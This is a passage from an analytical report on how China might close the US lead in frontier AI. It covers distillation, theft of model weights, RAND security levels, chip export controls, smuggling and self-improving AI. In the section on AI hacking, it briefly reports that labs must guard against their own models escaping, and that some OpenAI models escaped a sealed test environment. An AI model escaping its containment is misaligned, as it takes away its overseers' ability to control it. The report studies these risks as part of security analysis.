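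The US also introduced new limits on rented chips in the same months, so the defences can't have caused all of the delays. But if distillation mattered as little as the sceptics think, losing access to two teacher models should hardly have delayed GLM-5.5. The next few Chinese releases will be better evidence than anything published so far, especially if their scores fall behind in new skills but not in old ones.

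### Keeping the best model off the market

A lab can completely prevent distillation of a model by not letting outsiders use it. This would suit a lab with superintelligence, which could use the model for its own research.

Delaying releases would have a similar effect for a while. ChinaTalk argues that if American labs held each model back for another six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from. The models on sale would look closer together, but the real gap would probably stay about the same and might even widen. The other kinds of diffusion would continue, so withholding models would only delay the follower from catching up.

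Withholding the best models to keep rivals from training on their outputs has serious drawbacks. Labs pay for chips and research partly by selling access to their best models, and customers who can't buy one lab's best model may go to another lab. Outside researchers couldn't examine the strongest systems unless the lab gave them special access. The public and most of the government would then depend on the lab's own account of what its model could do and how safe it was.

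A lab could compromise by offering the model only inside its own products, where it has more control over what customers see. In February 2026 Interconnects did not expect any leading lab to stop selling direct access soon. Even if one did, Chinese labs could distill any comparable model that another American lab kept on sale. To prevent this, all the American labs would have to hold back, although each could make more money by selling while the others waited.

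## Theft of model weights and research secrets

Even if a lab keeps its best model off the market, a thief could copy the weights and run the model, or steal the unpublished methods behind it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears able to stop a determined state from stealing its models, although there is no public evidence that China has done so.

### What a thief would gain

A thief can use stolen weights right away. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only two other things the thief needs: enough chips to run the model, and the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that the thief could also remove the model's safeguards.

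Stolen methods take longer to use than stolen weights, but they can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes them as the capacity to build frontier AI. A thief without enough compute, data and skilled engineers would gain little from them. Methods are also harder to guard. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a lab has a chance of noticing someone copying them, but a casual conversation can give away an important idea.

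Suppose a Chinese lab is six months behind and steals the leader's newest model on 1 January. It runs the stolen model but continues its own research at the same speed as before.

| Date | The lab's own best model matches the leader's from | Best model it can run | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | July | Stolen model | None |
| 1 April | October | Stolen model | 3 months |
| 1 July | January | Stolen model or its own | 6 months |
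| 1 October | April | Its own | 6 months |

The lab that stole the model is level with the leader only on the day of the theft. By July its own models are as good as the stolen one, so the theft gives it no further advantage.

A real thief would probably do better, because it could train the stolen model further or distill it without the limits a lab faces when it has only a rival's answers.

A thief that took the methods as well might draw completely level, but it would then have nothing left to copy. In Gan's formula, the gap t months after such a theft is

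G₀(1 − e^(−δt)),

where G₀ is the gap before the theft. With Gan's main value for δ, 55 per cent of the old gap returns within six months and 80 per cent within a year. A spy with lasting access to the leader's systems could prevent this by stealing each new model.

A head start may not protect US labs if the stolen model can do AI research by itself. In Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that China could steal an automated AI researcher and start its own cycle of self-improvement. He added that China might even reach superintelligence first if it took fewer precautions than the US.

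### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report introduced the scale that labs and governments now use to discuss the security of model weights. Each level describes the strongest kind of attacker that a lab at that level could probably keep out.

| Level | Attackers a lab could probably keep out |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees |
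| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The attackers' abilities differ enormously. For example, RAND said when it announced the report that an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a weakness in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state might have more than an 80 per cent chance.

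At level 5, a lab keeps a model's weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, unless the model is serving customers. Even authorized staff can't take large amounts of data out of the room. The lab supervises everyone who has access and makes its own hardware and software or buys them from extremely reliable suppliers. It also needs eight independent layers of security, twice as many as at level 4.

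In 2024, RAND judged that no lab could yet reach level 5 and that labs would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. Some of the experts it interviewed doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

The SL5 Task Force, which includes security staff from frontier labs, is trying to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the group's first draft of the requirements. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It also notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so level 5 could come too late for the first models that most need it.

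### How secure the labs are now

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or slightly below. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), this suggests they can withstand conventional cyberattacks but not espionage by technically advanced states.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes two former White House officials criticizing the labs. Brianna Rosen, who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at level 3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the government should require them to do much more.

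In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its security was not good enough against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. OpenAI says it treats model security as a main priority and uses several layers of protection.

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) complained that the labs still operated like commercial technology companies. He pointed out that secure data centres take years to build, while models improve within months.

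In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. In November it postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

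Commercial pressure alone probably won't bring the labs to security level 5. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies spend too little on security because they would suffer only a fraction of the harm from a theft. For example, if China stole OpenAI's best model, Anthropic would also lose much of its lead over Chinese labs, however well it had protected its own models.

### Known thefts and leaks

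The Israeli news site ynet noted that the Financial Times report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models. But RAND counted one clear earlier case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of one of the best models of the time leaked permanently. It cited a Meta model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral whose leak came to light in early 2024.

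In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. These included the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors took no weights, but the case shows that outsiders can sometimes gain access to an unreleased model.

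Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, committed the best-documented theft of AI research secrets. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he copied confidential files to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of chips to train a large model. Prosecutors eventually counted more than 1,000 files, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

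While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. One Zhisuan document mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors alleged that an intern used Ding's identity card to make Ding appear to be in the office while he was promoting the company in China.

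In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. The US State Department later imposed sanctions on Ding's business network, and Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

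In his August ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet Ding kept copying files for almost a year, and a trained spy might do much better. But Zhisuan has not become one of China's leading labs, which fits RAND's point that stolen methods are of little use without chips and skilled staff.

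The lack of a known theft by the Chinese state is only weak evidence that none has happened, because spies try to leave no trace. The persistent lag of Chinese models is slightly better evidence, because Chinese labs would probably have caught up by now if they had regularly received the best American weights. But the Chinese government could have stolen a model and kept it for its own use, and public tests wouldn't reveal that.

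### Can the US rely on a lead that China could steal?

Parrack, writing for the research organization Forethought in October 2026, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight. He argues that the US can't rely on the lead until its labs are secure, and that slowing down would give them time to fix their security.

The risk of theft is a strong argument against counting on a monopoly. A lab might plan to use a six-month monopoly on superintelligence to test the system and build defences, but a theft could end the monopoly on its first day, and the lab might not find out for months.

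One reply is that a thief would still be short of chips. Parrack accepts this and considers compute the real American advantage. With a ninth of the compute, China could run about a ninth as many copies of the same model. By Gan's square-root rule, it would then do research at about a third of the American speed, and the US would pull ahead again.

But the American monopoly would already be over. Both countries would have the same superintelligence, and the US advantage would depend on how much its extra copies helped. For example, a ninth of the copies might be enough for China to find weaknesses in its own defences, but not to match American research in every field.

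The other reply is that tighter security would slow the leader's own research. Under the SL5 Task Force's draft, each site that holds weights could send out only a limited amount of data over a network. Staff would have to move any more than that on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

Protecting methods could disrupt research even more. The highest security level described by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues includes travel restrictions, on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work. Researchers with access to one top secret area couldn't work in another, although AI research often depends on combining ideas from different areas.

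Nobody has published a good estimate of how much security measures would slow a lab down. If a theft would wipe out a six-month lead, measures that delay the lab by six weeks use up a quarter of that lead, so they are worthwhile if they lower the chance of theft by more than 25 percentage points. Rules that slowed research by a fifth for a year would delay the lab by 2.4 months and would have to lower the chance by more than 40 points.

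This calculation treats every month of the lead as equally valuable. A month would probably be worth much more once a lab had AI that could do its own research, so it makes sense to accept the largest delays just before then. But secure buildings and specialized chips take years to prepare, so the labs would have to start on them long before they knew when they would be needed. All the leading American labs would also have to take part, because a thief needs to steal only one model as good as the best.

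### Does AI that can hack help the thief or the lab?

AI can help a lab find weaknesses before an attacker does. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and is using Claude to help replace outside software with its own. A lab can search its systems for weaknesses with a model that nobody else has yet. If Chinese models are six to seven months behind at hacking, as Epoch AI estimated for GLM-5.3, the lab has about that long to fix those weaknesses before a Chinese model can find them.

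However, attackers don't have to wait for Chinese models to improve. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes suspected state-sponsored groups that used Claude itself in cyber operations. The lab also has to find and close every good way in, because a thief needs only one.

The labs' own AI agents create further risks. Anthropic found that its use of autonomous agents had outgrown its traditional methods of controlling and monitoring access. It now has to guard against its own models escaping its systems, as well as against human intruders. OpenAI has disclosed that some of its models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

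Better software can't do much to stop people who know a lab's secrets from leaking them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who rated spying through people as highly feasible for every kind of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. AI could help a lab notice unusual staff behaviour, but it can't stop an employee from taking a bribe or talking too freely at a party.

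AI will probably help thieves most in the next few years, while labs are still finding and fixing existing security flaws. Later it may favour labs that keep their weights in a few places and check all the software around them. Research methods will be harder to protect because many employees have to know them. A US lab could therefore keep a superintelligent model to itself and still lose the knowledge that a Chinese lab would need to train its own.

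## Chips and computing power

A Chinese lab that copies an American method or steals a model still needs chips to use it. Chips are much harder to copy than methods or models, and American export controls (rules that restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking machines) keep them scarce in China. That scarcity alone could explain most of Chinese labs' current lag of six to seven months behind American labs. If Chinese labs had only Chinese chips, the lag might grow to a year or more.

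### Why chips are hard to copy

A leading AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies. Logic dies do the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them hold the data, and a base with thousands of tiny wires carries data between the two. Epoch AI uses these components to explain where Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, falls behind Nvidia.

Huawei's main difficulty is manufacturing. Nvidia designs its chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, printing the circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which can draw very fine patterns. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that only the Dutch company ASML has ever built the machines for this. Export controls keep those machines out of China.

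SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older machines and expose the same layer of a chip several times to get finer patterns. This slows production and raises costs. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until at least 2030 and doubts that China will have its own extreme ultraviolet machines before then.

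Huawei can compensate by making its dies larger or putting more of them into each package. But a larger die is more likely to contain a defect, and a mistake in assembling a large package wastes everything in it. Huawei also links more chips together. One of its systems connects 384 chips, compared with 72 in a comparable Nvidia rack. Epoch considers linking chips the area where Huawei competes best.

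For now, memory limits Huawei even more than logic does. CXMT, the largest Chinese memory manufacturer, has only begun to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in quantity. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million such dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

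### Huawei makes about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia

Analysts compare AI chips by counting how many of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, would have the same computing power on paper. Epoch estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, equal to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei would then produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 per cent under Epoch's most favourable assumptions for Huawei.

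Even this output depends partly on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch expects that supply to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. By then Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, a combined advantage of about a hundredfold.

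Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, puts Huawei's output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. These figures match a scenario that McGuire made deliberately generous to Huawei, in which it makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. McGuire's middle scenario assumes half as many. In both scenarios, Huawei's output falls relative to Nvidia's even though Huawei makes twice as many chips in 2027, because Nvidia is also making more chips and is improving them faster than Huawei is.

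Other estimates are lower, partly because they count different things. In testimony in June 2026, Feith cited the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which compares Huawei with all American production. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* counts only Huawei's 750,000 newest chips, about half the total in Epoch's estimate.

| Source | Comparison | 2026 | 2027 |
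|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, generous scenario | Huawei and Nvidia | 4% | 2% |
| McGuire, middle scenario | Huawei and Nvidia | Under 3% | 1% |
| Epoch AI | Huawei and Nvidia | Under 4% | About 1% with Chinese memory only |
| Institute for Progress | Huawei and all US production | 1–2% | No figure |
| Perry World House | Huawei's newest chips and US competitors | Under 1% | No figure |

Some analysts are more optimistic about China. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of logic dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for Huawei. But logic dies are of little use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts Chinese HBM only one generation behind, while Epoch says two. Even if Futurum is right about the quality, Huawei would need far more HBM than Chinese factories now produce.

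### The American advantage in total computing power

China has more of the world's computing power than Huawei's output suggests, because it has bought many Nvidia chips. In 2024 Chinese customers legally received about a million Nvidia chips, while Huawei made only 200,000 AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two separate estimates of China's computing power, both equivalent to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, though the true figure could be several times higher or lower. Nvidia makes about eight times that much computing power in 2026 alone.

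The US lead in AI chips seems to be growing. AI Futures Project put the US at 75 per cent of the world's AI chips in 2024 and China at 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave 77 and 12 per cent, or more than six to one. In October 2026 Parrack put the ratio at nine to one. These estimates use different methods, so the trend is uncertain, but Nvidia makes 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, so a growing lead would be expected.

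Parrack considers this advantage more important than the lead of a few months in AI models. The leading US lab has 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese rival, which makes American research perhaps 1.9 times faster. The US lab could therefore match its rival's research with about 29 per cent of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

The rest of the argument is about how much AI each country could run. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the US has nine. If China uses half its unit for research and an American project matches it, China has 0.5 units left and the US has 8.5, or 17 times as much. The US could then run several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker, even if both countries' models were equally good. As with a theft, this would give the US an advantage but not a monopoly.

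### How long a lag the chip shortage should cause

The earlier formula for how long a follower must wait for cheaper methods left out growth in its own compute. Effective compute, which is raw computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, takes account of both. If it grows g-fold a year on both sides, and the follower knows the same methods but has k times less compute, the lag is

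s = ln k / ln g years.

According to McGuire, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Methods have improved 2.7-fold a year, according to the estimate from 231 language models cited earlier. Multiplying the two rates gives a g of about 11. The right-hand column below uses an assumed tenfold yearly improvement in methods instead, which makes g 42.

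| Follower's compute disadvantage | Lag if g is 11 | Lag if g is 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 6 months | 4 months |
| 9-fold | 11 months | 7 months |
| 25-fold | 16 months | 10 months |

With the slower growth, each doubling of the disadvantage in computing power adds three and a half months to the lag. Parrack's 3.5-fold difference between leading labs therefore gives a lag of six months, almost exactly what testers have measured, so chip scarcity could account for nearly all of the lag. With the faster growth, each doubling adds a little over two months, and the disadvantage would have to be almost eightfold to explain the measured lag.

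*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. The formula gives eleven months for a tenfold advantage if g is 11, so the essay's estimate implies similar or slower progress.

The formula fits some labs badly. Z.ai spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025, so the formula puts it at least eleven months behind, but testers put its GLM-5.2 model only two to seven months behind. Z.ai may have made up the difference by distilling American models and copying methods, or it may use a larger share of its chips for training. RAND notes that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models.

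### If China pooled its chips

Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to one holds only while both countries divide their chips among many companies. In *Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project imagines that China begins to pool its chips in 2026 and gives one national project two thirds of them, or 10 per cent of the world's total. The leading American company has 15 to 20 per cent. That is only 1.5 to 2 times the Chinese project's share, which under the formula means a lag of two to three and a half months.

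That scenario assumed that the US had five times as much compute as China. If it had nine times as much, a US lab with a fifth of the American total would have 2.7 times as much compute as a Chinese project with two thirds of China's, and the Chinese project would lag by about five months. If the US lab had a tenth of the American total, it would have 1.35 times as much compute as the Chinese project, and the lag would be about a month and a half.

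Pooling chips also weakens Parrack's argument that the US could match Chinese research with a small share of its compute. If China put half its compute into one research project, a US lab with a tenth of US compute would need more than half of its own to keep up. American labs could pool their chips too, but they are rivals and would probably need the government to bring them together.

Since 2022, China has tried to share computing power through a national network that CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* compares to an electricity grid. But training is easiest when all the chips are in one place, so a network of scattered data centres can't easily replace a single large one. As mentioned earlier, Chan found that Beijing had left Alibaba and Tencent in charge of their own data centres. Beijing could change that if it became convinced superintelligence was close, but moving and connecting the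 chips would take time.

### Licensed sales of Nvidia chips

The US has changed its limits on chip sales to China several times. It first restricted advanced chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022. A year later it tightened the rules to stop Nvidia from selling chips designed to fall just below the limits, as HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* recounts. The 2023 rules also covered more chipmaking equipment and applied to more countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. In December 2024, the US also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

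In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked even the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. By July it had reversed that decision, according to The Independent's *Nvidia CEO downplays role in lifting US ban on chip sales*. In December 2025 it also allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. President Trump said the sales would help American companies stay ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren said the sales risked "turbo-charging" China's bid for technological and military dominance.

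The rules for these sales took effect in January 2026. The US government would review each application and collect a 25 per cent tariff, and China could receive at most half as many chips as American customers. By May the government had approved 879,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD, out of 3.4 million requested, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so these chips would have roughly matched the processing power of Huawei's entire output for 2026.

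Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached Chinese data centres, because Beijing limited imports to protect its own chipmakers. Tencent and ByteDance received 10,000 each in August, according to BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter.

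On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200 chips to China, without explaining why. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the previous quarter, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

McGuire saw Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips. That explanation is less convincing now that Beijing has been offered much better chips and kept most of them out for months. Beijing seems willing to accept slower AI progress now in exchange for a stronger chip industry later. It could still change its mind, and if it let in the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, China's stock would grow by about a fifth.

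### Smuggling and the Megaspeed affair

Smugglers have also supplied Chinese labs. In one case cited in Anthropic's paper, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

Another investigation concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that reportedly bought $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips starting in June 2024. The chips went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve Chinese customers, according to New York Times reporting summarized in Malaysiakini's *Jensen back as Nvidia CEO*. An American trade official who visited one site found unopened boxes of chips. Officials suspected these were going to China but had no conclusive evidence.

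Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. China denies that she was a spy. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November after President Trump intervened. The next day the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*.

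Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said investigators were still examining whether Megaspeed was a front for Chinese buyers and whether any violations at Nvidia were isolated or part of its culture, according to VOA's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO as US probes alleged chip exports*.

Epoch puts the price of a top Nvidia chip at roughly $40,000, so $4.8 billion would buy about 120,000. That is a small part of China's total, but almost half the number in the largest American data centre at the end of 2025. Smuggling on this scale could keep one lab near the frontier without changing the national ratio much. Smuggled memory would help Huawei less. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, it would produce only 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

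### Rented chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they couldn't buy. The Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their best models in south-east Asian data centres. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's AI compute by more than 60 per cent.

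A rule that took effect on 19 November largely closed this route. Foreign data centres now need an American licence to give a company headquartered in China access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. The limit also applies to intermediaries, linked data centres that share work, and chips already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences.

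Operators already serving Chinese customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, and the department will consider each request separately. The rule's effect therefore depends on how many licences the department grants. The rule may also face a legal challenge. The department had supported a bill to extend its authority to rented computing power, which suggests it was unsure whether it already had that authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not by May.

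If rentals had been adding 60 per cent to China's compute, losing them would multiply its compute disadvantage by 1.6. Under the formula, the lag would grow by about two months, to eight or nine months in total. Tom's Hardware also arrived at nine months, using a different method, and reported that Asia now has spare computing capacity because Chinese customers can't rent it.

Moonshot would lose much more than average, because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need a year or longer if it loses all its foreign capacity, according to sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. One source thought Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, is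 looking for capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors.

The rule could also further delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which better American defences against distillation were already holding up. In the meantime, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, built on an older model with 750 billion parameters, a quarter of the number planned for GLM-5.5.

Chan expects the two measures to slow different stages of training, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Defences against distillation mainly slow the further training that improves an existing model, while a shortage of rented chips mainly slows pretraining, the long first stage that a lab repeats for each new flagship. If Chan is right, Chinese labs will keep releasing improved versions of their old models for a while, and the gap will become visible when American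 labs release a larger generation of models.

### Can China's electricity make up for its chips?

China has about 3,400 gigawatts of electricity generating capacity, roughly two and a half times the US total, according to *The Mirror Scarcity 镜像稀缺* (2026). It added 370 gigawatts in 2024. Morgan Stanley forecasts that the US will be 47 gigawatts short by 2028.

Cheap electricity helps China run less energy-efficient chips. In September Z.ai was reported to have opened a one-gigawatt data centre without any Nvidia chips. But Qian points out that power is useless for AI without chips and memory, and that industry uses almost two thirds of China's electricity.

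Electricity could help China mainly by limiting the US. American labs can't use new chips without power, so a severe shortage would stop the ratio of American to Chinese computing power from growing. The AI Futures Project expects American companies to find enough power until at least 2028, but thinks China would be in a stronger position if the decisive progress came in the 2030s.

### Could tighter controls secure a lead of one to two years?

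In May 2026 Anthropic argued that the US and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the remaining loopholes. Its paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, governments have stopped most chip smuggling, rental of chips abroad and distillation of American models, and have tightened controls on chipmaking equipment. Chinese labs don't reach the 2028 abilities of US labs until 2029 or 2030. In the second, governments have done little or have loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

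Anthropic cites a study which found that stricter limits would give the US about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, only slightly more than Parrack's ratio of nine to one. The table below shows the lag for several national ratios, assuming that g is 11 and that the ratio between leading labs changes in proportion to the national one.

| National ratio | Ratio between leading labs | Lag from compute alone |
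|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 (Parrack) | 3.5 to 1 | 6 months |
| 11 to 1 (study cited by Anthropic) | 4.3 to 1 | 7 months |
| 25 to 1 (Nvidia's and Huawei's 2026 output) | 10 to 1 | 11 months |
| 100 to 1 (Huawei with Chinese memory only) | 39 to 1 | 18 months |

A 12-month lead would require a national ratio of about 29 to one, so 11 to one is not enough. The ratio could rise if China had to rely on Huawei, but its existing Nvidia chips would delay the change for several years. A 24-month lead would require about 330 to one, far above any current estimate.

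The formula assumes that both sides know the same methods, but Anthropic also wants to stop distillation. If Chinese methods were also a year out of date, the lag would grow by about five months. The US could then lead by 12 to 16 months, but only if it restricts chips, rentals and know-how at the same time and China doesn't pool its chips. If methods improve tenfold a year, a ratio of 25 to one gives a lag of only seven months.

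### Do the controls make China self-reliant?

Critics say export controls create the competitor they are meant to prevent. *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an August 2025 opinion article in the Hindustan Times, argued that the controls had pushed Chinese companies to make their own chips and fill the market Nvidia had to leave. One of its examples was that Z.ai's GLM-4.5 ran on only eight Nvidia H20 chips. That means customers could use the model cheaply, but it doesn't show how many chips Z.ai needed to develop it.

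There is better evidence that Chinese labs are switching to Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that the use of Chinese chips seemed to accelerate as US export controls tightened, first for running models and then for training them. In August 2025 DeepSeek delayed a model because training on Huawei chips had failed, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Less than a year later, Meituan trained a model entirely on Chinese chips.

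Anthropic replies that Beijing began its large chip programmes years before the controls and still can't make enough advanced chips. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of having American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's progress towards self-reliance. The hundreds of thousands of H200s stuck in Hong Kong also support Anthropic's argument. Trump had hoped that selling China better chips would reduce demand for Chinese ones, but Beijing protected that demand by keeping most of the American chips out.

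The two sides are partly talking about different periods. Chan expects the new restrictions to widen the gap in the near term but make China less vulnerable to such restrictions later. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the Chinese chip industry, told VOA that 2027 would be critical because it would show whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

AI Futures Project thinks China could make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if the US enforces its export controls as loosely as it did in 2025, and only in the late 2030s if the US enforces them strictly and extends them to key equipment and components. Huawei's plans suggest a similar date. It intends to get around SMIC's limits by stacking logic dies, but its first AI chip made this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to do the same with much finer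 circuits. If US labs build superintelligence before then, Chinese labs will probably still be short of chips. If it takes until the late 2030s, China may be able to make any chips the US could withhold.

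## Whether AI that improves AI widens the gap

Once AI does much of the research on better AI, a Chinese lab could stay six months behind an American one and still fall far behind in ability. The gap in ability grows as long as progress speeds up, and closes if progress hits a ceiling. AI has already begun to speed up research at Anthropic, but probably not yet enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

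In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces stronger AI, which then does better research. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that the explosion may not follow even if AI does all the research, because each discovery may be harder to make than the last.

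### The same lag, a larger gap

Gan models a run of 18 months. It begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, which counts as ability 0, and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, which counts as ability 1. At the end, better AI makes research ten times as productive as at the start. The lab's chips also double every six months, which doubles its research speed every year. With Gan's values, ability F grows after t months at a monthly rate of

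0.0123 × 10^F × 2^(t/12).

The first factor is the speed at the start, the second is the help researchers get from better AI, and the third comes from the additional chips. By month 18 the leader is progressing 28 times as fast as at the start.

Suppose a follower goes through exactly the same run six months later:

| Month | Leader's ability | Follower's ability | How many times more productive the leader's AI makes research |
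|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.06 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 2.1 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 5.1 |

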